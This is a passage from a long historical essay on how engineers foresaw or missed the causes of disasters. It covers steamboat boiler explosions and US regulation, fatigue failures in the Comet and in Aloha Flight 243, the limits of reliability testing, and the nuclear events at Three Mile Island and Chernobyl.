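Knowledge also reached the boats slowly. Only 500 copies of the Institute's report appeared separately, although its journal also printed the findings. In 1849, the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts. At New Orleans in December 1850, someone offered the engineer of the *Knoxville* a pamphlet on explosions. He declined it, saying he understood his business, and his boat exploded the same day. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) takes the story from the captain of a neighbouring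 steamboat, who was promoting the safety device described in the pamphlet.

Congress passed a much stronger law in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could also license engineers and order repairs at any time. Boats had to carry enough equipment to keep their boilers supplied with water, and one safety valve had to be in a locked case. The law barred officials from issuing papers to passenger steamers that did not comply. The Philadelphia panel had proposed both the locked valve and testing thirty-five years earlier.

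### Whether the law worked

Langlois and colleagues doubt the usual story that steamboats were growing more dangerous until Congress intervened. They divided explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. By this measure, the explosion rate in 1847–51 was about a fifth of the rate in 1825–29. The annual number of explosions still rose from 4 in 1825 to 10 in 1851 because traffic had grown about 36-fold, so newspapers had more of them to report.

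The economists credit part of the improvement to better workmanship. In the years just before 1852, more boats adopted what rivermen called the "doctor", a pump with its own engine that kept the boiler supplied with water while the boat was docked. Boilermakers replaced cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of boilers. Glass gauges, which let an engineer see the water level, became practical around 1850, when glassmakers developed a type that steam did not cloud. The Institute had criticised the older gauges in the 1830s, but a good replacement did not yet exist, so for that hazard at least, part of the delay was technical.

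The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but explosions fell sharply after the 1852 law. The economists' figures imply 16 explosions and 238 deaths on the western rivers in 1852, against 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. A one-year drop could be luck, so they also projected the earlier trend forward. The rate of explosions from 1853 to 1860 was 63 per cent below the projection. The gap narrowed from 77 per cent in the first year to 42 per cent in the last, which suggests that the law hastened some improvement that would have come anyway.

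New pumps and gauges could explain part of the drop. The economists tested whether a break in 1848, 1850, 1854 or 1856 fitted the data as well as one in 1852. The earlier dates showed no significant effect, and the later ones showed a weaker one. The economists still conclude that federal research and publication may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their results give this little support. If the 10,000 copies printed in 1849 had made a large difference, a break in 1850 should have shown it. The analysis is a first draft based on 36 years of imperfect records, but as it stands it favours enforced testing.

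The inspectors did not always enforce good science, so practical men were not always wrong to resist scientific advice. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, had invented a safety guard that used a fusible alloy to warn of an overheated boiler. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt found that it apparently worked poorly, and that government and academic chemists were still trying to make an accurate alloy for it. Steamboat engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", partly because they resented losing control of their machinery, and forced them out of use by the early 1860s.

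### Boilers on land

The 1852 law did not apply to locomotives or factories, and Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* pointed out that it also exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* complained that hundreds of high-pressure boilers stood in city cellars, and that the authorities had not acted even after a terrible explosion two years earlier.

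Interest in the causes continued for decades. *Boiler Explosions*, an online archive for heating engineers, lists an 1872 article refuting a theory of "explosive electricity". Congress authorised new inquiries in 1873, and President Rutherford Hayes's *Special Message* forwarded the commission's progress report in February 1878, forty-two years after the Institute's first report.

Insurance gave factory owners a more direct reason to maintain their boilers, because an insurer that must pay for an explosion has reason to inspect the boiler first and refuse to cover a bad one. Leveson reports that American companies insured equipment only if its makers and operators took great care over safety. But Leveson also reports that boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905 and only 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century. The United States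 had about twice as many people, which cannot explain a 27-fold difference, although a proper comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country.

In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a uniform boiler code in 1914–15, about 78 years after the Franklin Institute's first report. The effective steamboat law came 16 years after that report.

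Engineers were still learning about boilers during those 78 years, so not all of that time was delay in applying what the Institute had found. Bowditch, a museum curator, explains that the ASME code bars boilers with lap seams, where one plate overlaps the next, from high-pressure service after twenty years. Cracks grow slowly in such seams, so a boiler can run for years before it becomes dangerous. A short test on a new boiler would not have revealed this.

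### Ignorance and incentives

Leveson argues that the use of high-pressure steam spread faster than scientific understanding of it, and that knowledge of boilers lagged behind the rapid progress on engines. Makers added safety valves and melting plugs, but explosions kept increasing. She thinks these devices failed because their designers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. The faulty alloys support her view, as does the long life of the hydrogen theory, since an engineer who blames hydrogen may overlook a corroded plate or a rising pressure reading.

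The alternative view is that people knew enough to prevent many explosions but had too little reason to do so. Leveson's account also has evidence for this, including incentives to override safety devices and hostility to regulation. The strongest evidence is the pressure test, because an inspector can find many weak boilers by pumping them to one and a half times their working pressure, without knowing why they are weak. The Philadelphia panel recommended such tests in 1817 while admitting that it did not know what caused explosions. Ignorance explains much of the harm in the early years and the failure of particular devices, but after 1836 weak law and poor incentives explain more of the delay in preventing explosions.

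Watt had named the hazard before high-pressure engines came into wide use. Engineers did not understand the mechanism when the explosions began, and the Institute's tests corrected several of their errors. They knew some remedies by 1817 but lacked others, such as reliable glass gauges, until about 1850. Disasters finally led Congress to require steamboat owners to adopt the remedies. Owners of factory boilers had inspection and insurance before they had a uniform code, but by 1905 inspection and insurance had still not brought American deaths close to the British figure.

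## Metal fatigue in the Comet and the Boeing 737

Like old boilers with lap seams, aircraft can run for years before slow cracking makes them dangerous. Repeatedly applying and removing a load can break metal, even if the load is far smaller than the one that would snap it in a single pull. Engineers call this metal fatigue. A crack starts, usually at a hole, corner or scratch where stress concentrates, and grows a little each time the load returns until the remaining metal breaks.

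By 1950 engineers had studied metal fatigue for a century. They began in the 1840s, after apparently sound machine parts started to fail with age. By the 1870s they had documented how various alloys behaved, though Downer notes that the cause remained obscure. Most iron-based metals do not fatigue below a certain stress. The aluminium alloys used in aircraft have no clear lower limit, so even modest loads may eventually crack them. The metal also keeps its original strength until cracking begins, so a strength test the day before would not detect the fatigue.

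Aircraft designers knew most about metal fatigue in wings. Gusts bend a wing many times in a flight, and by 1951 this repeated bending had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. Designers therefore began to test wings by loading them repeatedly. A pressurised cabin goes through only one large cycle per flight, expanding as the aircraft climbs and contracting as it descends. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), nobody realised until about mid-1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, that cabins might need precautions against fatigue beyond the usual strength tests.

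### The Comet's fatigue tests

The British company de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946, and the aircraft became the first jet airliner in passenger service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. To keep the air breathable, the cabin held a pressure of 8¼ pounds per square inch above the air outside, roughly 50 per cent more than usual.

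De Havilland knew it was going beyond its experience and relied on tests. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and to be designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice. The company believed a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which drew up the British requirements, agreed.

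Engineers pressurized a 26-foot test section of the Comet's front cabin about thirty times to between one and two times its working pressure, and 2,000 times to slightly above it. When the authorities began to propose fatigue tests for cabins, de Havilland put the same section through another 16,000 cycles at working pressure. By September 1953 the section had withstood 18,000 cycles, and then its skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company wanted a service life of about 10,000 flights, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

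The mistake was to use one specimen for both kinds of test. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, double pressure stretched the metal at the window corners too far to spring back, a process known as cold-working. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed the stretched metal, so later cycles pulled on it less. The corners of the test section therefore resisted fatigue better than those of any Comet in service, since no production Comet had been put under double pressure.

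De Havilland had not calculated the highest stress at the window corners. Its estimate of 28,000 pounds per square inch was an average over a strip two or three inches wide, and the alloy broke at about 65,000. After the crashes, government engineers used strain gauges to estimate the stress at the edge of a window and got 43,000. De Havilland doubted this figure because the stress at double pressure would then have been 86,000, which should have broken the test section. The court's technical assessors answered that ductile metal yields at an overstressed point, which relieves the stress there. This yielding kept the corner from breaking in the strength test, but it also made the corner a poor specimen for the fatigue test.

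Ordinary variation between aircraft probably cannot explain why the test section lasted so much longer than one of the two Comets lost in 1954. Experts told the court that highly stressed cabins built to the same drawings could differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine. Even if the test section had been the strongest possible, the weakest Comet might have lasted 2,000 flights. The lost Comet had made only 900, a twentieth of what the test section withstood.

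### Two crashes and a water tank

On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba while climbing out of Rome, and all 35 people on board died. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended its Comet services and set up a committee with the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board. The committee considered gusts, faulty controls, vibration of the control surfaces, fatigue, a burst cabin and fire, and thought fire was the most likely cause. It was concerned about fatigue mainly in the wings.

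De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 test cycles removed any doubt about the cabin. If the cabin had never been tested, the committee might have suspected it sooner. Instead, engineers modified the aircraft to guard against every possibility "that imagination has suggested", as the Board's chairman told the minister. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

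The government withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate. Ten days after the Naples crash, Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue. His engineers put the Comet G-ALYU in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would release little energy if it split. With air inside, it would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence.

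G-ALYU had made 1,230 flights before it went into the test tank. After the equivalent of about 1,830 more, its cabin split from the corner of a window. Wreckage from Elba then confirmed that the Comet that crashed there had failed in the same general way. An Italian fishing boat trawling a wider area of the seabed brought up a piece of the cabin roof, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole in it.

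The Board's chief technical officer, W. Tye, was not fully convinced. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. A Farnborough expert replied that the three lives differed by little more than three to one, well within the expected range. Tye could name no other cause, and the court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash. The Farnborough engineers gave no definite opinion on the Naples crash because they had too little wreckage, but said the same explanation appeared to fit.

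### The square windows

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report places the first fracture of the Elba aircraft at a small window in the roof that covered a radio aerial, not at a passenger window. A former junior member of the Farnborough team, writing in IMechE's *Readers letters*, also remembers a rectangular opening in the roof. The popular explanation, that the Comet crashed because it had square windows, is less specific. UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* gives this explanation, and Downer repeats it, adding that aircraft have had oval windows ever since.

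The Comet's windows were "squarish", as the FAA calls them, with rounded corners. Their shape did matter, because stress builds up where the skin has to carry its load around a tight corner, and the cabin split at a side window in the tank test. But the court blamed high stress around windows and other openings in general, together with local weak points such as bolt holes and small cracks. The story about square windows also leaves out an earlier test, which is more useful to anyone who relies on testing. In 1953, De Havilland saw a crack at a window corner and thought it harmless because it appeared so late in the test.

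British engineers had identified cabin fatigue as a hazard well over a year before the Elba crash, though only after the Comet entered service. They understood fatigue in general, but they did not know how high the stress rose at the corners of the Comet's cabin openings or how badly the strength test had distorted the fatigue test. In June 1953 the Board drafted a remedy, proposing a test of 15,000 cycles at above working pressure and suggesting that parts such as window frames might have to withstand three times the working pressure. The crashes led to the grounding, and from 1956 British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not undergone strength tests.

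The tank test did not depend on anything learned from the wreckage, so de Havilland could have run one before passengers flew, if it had doubted its cabin and been willing to sacrifice a fuselage. The court did not blame the company for relying on the strength test, because that was good practice by the standards of the time. As with the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, accidents prompted a test that could have been done earlier.

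### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

De Havilland designed the Comet for a safe life, a number of flights within which the structure should not fail. Boeing designed its jets to be fail-safe, so that a cracked part would not bring down the aircraft. On the 737, it attached strips called tear straps to the skin at ten-inch intervals. If the skin tore, the straps would turn the crack aside, and a single panel would flap open and let the pressure out harmlessly.

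Boeing designed the 737's fuselage to tolerate a tear of up to 40 inches. It expected the largest tears to come from broken engine blades, so it tested a pressurised section by driving two 15-inch blades through the skin. The holes stayed below 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as intended. To test for fatigue, Boeing pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

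On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of its fuselage tore away. The flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing disappeared through the opening and died. Wind and debris injured 65 people, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

Boeing joined the overlapping skin panels of early 737s with both glue and rivets. The glue came on a tape that factory workers had to keep refrigerated until they applied it. The tape stuck badly if it was so cold that it collected moisture, or if it warmed too soon and began to set early. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water seeped between poorly glued panels, corroded them and forced them apart. This put more stress on the rivets, and fatigue cracks grew from the rivet holes.

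Engineers knew that small cracks could appear at many rivet holes, a condition they called multiple site damage. They did not think it especially dangerous, because they believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. But short cracks can join. In a row of rivets an inch apart, with a short crack on each side of every hole, a break between two holes puts more load on the next strip of metal, which may break too. A row of cracks, each a fraction of an inch long, can become one crack several feet long almost at once. On Flight 243 the joined crack was longer than the straps could stop.

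Boeing's tests missed this because they separated conditions that occurred together in service. The blade test cut through sound skin, so the metal beyond the cut was strong enough for the straps to work. The fatigue test used a new, well-glued fuselage in a dry laboratory. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but its glue was good and it had not flown in Hawaii. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years on short flights through salt air. Engineers can simulate decades of flights in a much shorter test by pressurizing the fuselage more rapidly, but that does not speed up corrosion to match.

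### Epistemic accidents

Downer uses Aloha to illustrate his idea of an epistemic accident. Boeing's engineers wrongly believed, based on calculations, tests and years of service, that cracks would grow slowly and that the straps would limit any tear. Downer argues that some accidents of this kind will always happen, because engineers sometimes can't distinguish a false belief from a true one until something breaks.

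He compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents on five points. They agree only on the first, and even there for different reasons.

| Question | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers foresee it? | No, because small faults can combine in too many ways | No, because the evidence supports the false belief |
| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
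| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
| Does it overturn engineering knowledge? | Rarely | Yes |
| How much can engineers learn from its details? | Little | A great deal |

The Comet fits the third row well because a second aircraft failed within three months, apparently for the same reason. The last row is the best support so far for Petroski's strong claim.

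Whether Aloha belongs in this category is open to dispute. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, and the industry had long known that flaws in some early 737s made their skins crack. Aloha replied that the aircraft met every FAA requirement and that its maintenance was no worse than typical, and few if any penalties followed. Downer adds that inspectors who did not know that a row of tiny cracks was dangerous could see one without recognising it as a warning.

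This is a better defence of the inspectors than of the claim that the accident was unavoidable. More thorough inspection of the badly glued joints might have found the cracks even if nobody knew that they could join, just as steamboat inspectors could find weak boilers without knowing why they were weak. Before the accident, engineers had identified the hazard and had a partial remedy in closer inspection, but they had misjudged the mechanism. The accident made the industry rely less on a fixed safe life and more on damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that cracks exist and study how fast they grow so that inspectors can find them in time.

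Downer accepts that some readers will reject his example but says his argument does not depend on it. He reasons that if some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, epistemic accidents must exist. That reasoning is sound, but it does not show how common they are, and Downer calls them a small fraction of all accidents. He also concedes that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and he has no rule for telling a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

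A better test of the Comet would have required one fresh fuselage. For the 737, engineers would have had to think of combining bad glue with salt air, and then either wait nearly twenty years or find a reliable way to speed up the corrosion. The Aloha accident was therefore harder to prevent through testing, although better maintenance might still have prevented it.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

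Even realistic testing has a statistical limit. Downer (2009) reports in *When Failure is an Option* that the FAA requires each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. If a system fails at random at an average rate of r per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). After n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that r is below the value that would give such a run only a 5 per cent chance. That value is about 3/n, because e^(−rn) equals 0.05 when rn is almost exactly 3.

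Showing a rate below one per billion hours therefore requires n to be about three billion hours with no failures. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to fly that many hours. The Comet fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours when it was grounded for good in April 1954. Even if no Comet had crashed, that record could have shown only that fatal failures happened less often than about once in 8,300 hours.

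Downer (2017) writes in *The Aviation Paradox* that one system would take 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Even that would be too short to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once per billion hours, because a billion hours without failure gives only about 63 per cent confidence. The calculation also overstates confidence where fatigue is concerned, since it assumes a constant failure rate. A fleet of young aircraft may have had no failures while cracks are growing in all of them.

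Engineers make up for the lack of test hours with redundancy, which means fitting backups. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. Engineers can test each part to a modest standard and calculate a very high reliability for the pair. But the calculation works only if the failures are independent. If 1 per cent of the first part's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than calculated.

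Such common causes have occurred in service. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted when the aircraft descended out of the ash, and everyone survived. In 1989 shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems on a DC-10, which the industry had considered impossible. The 737's tear straps were also a kind of backup, and on the Aloha aircraft one weakened joint ran past several of them.

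### Design stability

Airliners appear to be as reliable as their makers predict. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that this reliability should be impossible if it depended on tests and calculations alone, and that the industry's formal account of its methods hides how it succeeded. In his view, jetliners became reliable through decades of service, during which investigators examined failures and near misses for dangers that the tests had missed.

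A service record is a weaker guide once a design changes, so relying on it works only if designs stay much the same, which Downer calls design stability. This is one reason manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composites, despite the obvious advantages. They had spent decades learning how sheet metal fatigues, and much of that knowledge would not have carried over. The Comet, by contrast, introduced jet engines, twice the usual cruising height and a much higher cabin pressure all at once.

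The 3/n formula shows why stable designs matter. A fleet of 10,000 similar airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours a year and would need a century without major redesigns to reach three billion. Downer quotes the head of the FAA telling Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft is "not a year's process, but a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes FAA rules as the product of fifty years of data from commercial and military flying.

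Downer's explanation is more persuasive about proof than about design, because a system can fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone having proved that it would. Wide margins, good calculations and careful testing may have contributed more than he allows, but their contribution is hard to measure because analysis, testing and service experience all improved together. Stability also does not prevent every surprise. Aluminium was the best-understood material in aviation, yet the Aloha aircraft failed because few 737s had been in service as long, and it had aged in conditions nobody had tested.

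The method also depends on manufacturers choosing caution when it costs them money. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they cannot define the exact boundary between the two. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, does not count this as an epistemic accident, because the need for bolts was already well known. He worries that a company that misses bolts may also have stopped making the slow, expensive choices that made its earlier aircraft reliable.

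## Nuclear reactors, where the accidents had been described in advance

Airliners became safe partly because airlines flew them for decades and investigators studied what went wrong. Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors, argued in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973, printed in *Minerva* in 1974) that reactor builders could not do the same.

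Häfele started from the fact that any safety device can fail. Engineers can add backup devices to reduce the chance of failure below any number they choose, but never to zero. He attributed the remaining risk to incomplete knowledge of a particular plant's condition. Newton's laws govern every falling apple, but predicting the fall of one apple requires measuring its position and motion. Similarly, engineers may understand the physics of control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction, without knowing the exact condition of every rod in a plant. Research can in principle fill the gaps in our knowledge of physical laws, but measurement can only reduce the uncertainty about a plant's condition, not eliminate it.

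Engineers had traditionally dealt with that second gap by trial and error. Häfele thought this unacceptable for reactors because the possible consequences were too large for any country, and eventually for the globe. Reactor engineers therefore tested the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately, and inferred how the whole plant would behave. The inference depended on their understanding of how the parts affect one another. They could test a complete plant instead, but the larger and more particular the test, the less it shows about any other plant. At the extreme, it shows only that one device worked at one time and place. Häfele suggested calling such tests "happenings".

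Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality" for the situation in which engineers have to reason about accidents that should never happen and no experiment can settle the argument. He proposed two partial substitutes for experiment. People can compare the remaining risk with risks they already live with. They can also argue about each design in a formal licensing procedure, where engineers must answer their critics by a deadline and over several rounds. Häfele believed this exchange could take the place of trial and error.

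If he was right, engineers had to identify the important accidents through analysis and argument before they happened. What engineers knew before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima shows how far they succeeded.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Analysts described a catastrophic reactor accident before the United States had any commercial nuclear plants. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, together with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

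In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to calculate the risk. Sixty people worked on the project for three years at a cost of about $4 million. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually known as WASH-1400. The team had to estimate the risk because there was too little operating experience to measure it. Reactors of the relevant types had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, the team could conclude from that record with 95 per cent confidence only that a core melts less than once in about 67 reactor-years.

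Rasmussen's team planned to rely on fault trees. To draw one, an analyst starts with a failure, such as a cooling system not starting, and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Fault trees suited single systems but not accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. The team therefore added event trees, in which the analyst works forwards from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and draws a branch for each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of that accident. The team's study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant.

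The team screened thousands of paths and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For a hundred reactors, that means one chance in 200 each year. They calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. For a hundred reactors, they put the chance of an accident killing a thousand people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite hitting an American city. Häfele had recommended this kind of comparison.

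The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the commission's historian Thomas Wellock, describes how the report was received. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the executive summary hid how uncertain the figures were. The commission disowned the summary two months before the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down in March 1979.

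According to Wellock, WASH-1400 correctly predicted that small coolant leaks and operator error would contribute significantly to the risk of a meltdown. Both occurred at Three Mile Island. This general warning appeared in print more than three years before the accident, though many engineers had been thinking mainly about a large pipe suddenly rupturing.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Many of the events of the Three Mile Island accident had already occurred on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and a relief valve opened. Because a relay was missing from the relief valve's control circuit, the valve opened and closed rapidly about nine times and then stuck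 open.

The operators judged how much water was in the cooling circuit from the level in the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the circuit at the right pressure. As coolant escaped and the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level went off the top of the scale even though the circuit was losing water. The operators shut down the emergency injection pumps after about three minutes. One of the two auxiliary pumps for the steam generators also failed to come up to speed, and the generator it supplied ran dry.

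They worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve about 21 minutes into the event, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), a panel of independent experts. The Commission's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977) gives about 25 minutes. About 11,000 gallons of water escaped as steam inside the containment building. The steam tore off some insulation and dented a ventilation duct, but the fuel was unharmed.

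The Davis-Besse event happened at a lucky time. The reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power and had operated for the equivalent of only one day at full power, so its fuel gave off little heat after shutdown. Three Mile Island was at full power with well-used fuel, and its operators took 138 minutes to close the backup valve. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that night, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically.

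In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that the same event in a reactor at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed telling operators not to stop the injection pumps until they had confirmed that the water was too cool to boil. The company had not sent this advice to the plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later. If the operators there had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

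Dunn's memo meets the test set out earlier for a real foresight failure because it predated the accident, described the mechanism and reached people who could act on it.

### What WASH-1400 missed

In Babcock & Wilcox reactors of the time, any loss of the main water supply to the steam generators made the relief valve open, even if the auxiliary pumps worked. Rasmussen's team had modelled its pressurized-water reactor on the Westinghouse-built Surry plant in Virginia, so its event tree for such losses left out the possibility that the valve would fail to close after opening.

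In 1980 three fellows of the Advisory Committee, Edward Abbott, John Bickel and William Kastenberg, drew an event tree for Babcock & Wilcox plants, using mostly failure rates from WASH-1400. They assumed the following for each reactor:

- The main water supply to the steam generators fails three times a year.
- Half the time, the relief valve is in service rather than blocked off.
- The valve sticks open on 3 per cent of the occasions when it opens.
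- Each of three operators has a 0.3 chance of wrongly agreeing to cut the emergency injection, so all three do so with a chance of 0.3³, or 0.027.
- Each has a 0.5 chance of missing the stuck valve for the first fifteen minutes, so all three miss it with a chance of 0.5³, or 0.125.

The product, 3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.027 × 0.125, is about 0.00015, or once in 6,700 reactor-years. This one path would be three times as likely as all the meltdowns Rasmussen's team had counted for its reactors combined. The fellows pointed out that anybody could have done the calculation before the accident, since the data and the method already existed.

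The weakest assumption in the list is that three people in one control room make mistakes independently. The fellows acknowledged this, because the shift supervisor makes the final decision. They also doubted that cutting the injection at Davis-Besse was an operator error, since the written procedure called for it when the pressurizer level was high. Crew members who follow the same bad procedure will make the same mistake. If the calculation treats the crew as a single person, the result is 3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.5, about 0.007, or once in 150 reactor-years. Engineers at Électricité de France reported an even larger effect to the committee. By their account, the usual method gave the accident a probability of about 3 in 10 million, but linking the failures through the operators' mistakes raised it to as much as 6 in 1,000.

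Analysts had therefore identified the kind of accident but badly misjudged its likelihood, mainly because they treated human errors as unrelated to one another. Their estimates for hardware were more accurate. WASH-1400 estimated that a relief valve would stick open once in a hundred uses, and the commission's staff later counted about three failures in 150.

### Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island

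Perrow saw Three Mile Island as a normal accident, which nobody could have foreseen. His view is convincing for the people in the control room. According to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, they could not reasonably have known about any of the four failures that started the accident. A hydrogen explosion in the containment building, just under ten hours after the accident began, was a further surprise.

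Complexity helps explain why the crew at Three Mile Island was confused, but not why the manufacturer and the regulator failed to warn them in the eighteen months after similar events confused the crew at Davis-Besse. The closed valves on the emergency water supply at Three Mile Island had no exact counterpart at Davis-Besse, but operators discovered and opened them after eight minutes. Most of the damage came from the stuck valve, the misleading water level reading and the decision to cut the injection of cooling water, and all three had already occurred together at Davis-Besse, in a reactor of the same make.

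The accident changed practice quickly. From April 1979, the relief valve in Babcock & Wilcox reactors no longer opened routinely when the main water supply was lost. Utilities rewrote their procedures and retrained their operators, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates reports of events like the one at Davis-Besse. The accident also revived probabilistic risk assessment. Wellock reports that by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important in licensing reviews, regulation and deciding what to inspect.

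### The control rods at Ignalina

Engineers measured a dangerous fault in the Soviet RBMK reactor's emergency shutdown system more than two years before the Chernobyl accident. In late 1983, while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania before it entered service, they found that the power could briefly rise instead of falling when fully raised control rods began to move into the core.

The cause was a length of graphite that hung below the absorbing part of each rod. In an RBMK, graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, while water mostly absorbs them. The designers added the graphite to keep water out of the channel when operators raised a rod, so that fewer neutrons would be absorbed. But with the rod fully up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. When the rod moved down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the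 reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for a few seconds before the absorbing part arrived and slowed it.

The effect was too small to matter when many rods were already partly inserted. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group reported that the designers had told other RBMK plants about the problem and had said they would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. They did not make the planned changes, apparently because most people involved thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

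Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running. The RBMK's designers also knew that at low power, boiling tended to raise the reactor's power further, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. Specialists still disagree about whether the rods started the surge or added to one that had already begun.

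The designers understood each of the two main physical effects but misjudged how likely they were to occur together. They also had not made clear to operators that withdrawing too many rods could make the shutdown system dangerous. Operators knew that a minimum number of rods had to stay in the reactor, but many thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread.

In August 1986 Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the Chernobyl accident was mainly the result of operators breaking rules. The agency's advisory group largely accepted this at first, but in 1992 it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The changes made to the remaining RBMKs after the accident did not require any discovery from the wreckage. Plant staff installed extra absorbers and kept more rods in the core. Engineers redesigned the rods to eliminate the water beneath the graphite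 and made emergency shutdown much faster.

### The tsunami estimate for Fukushima

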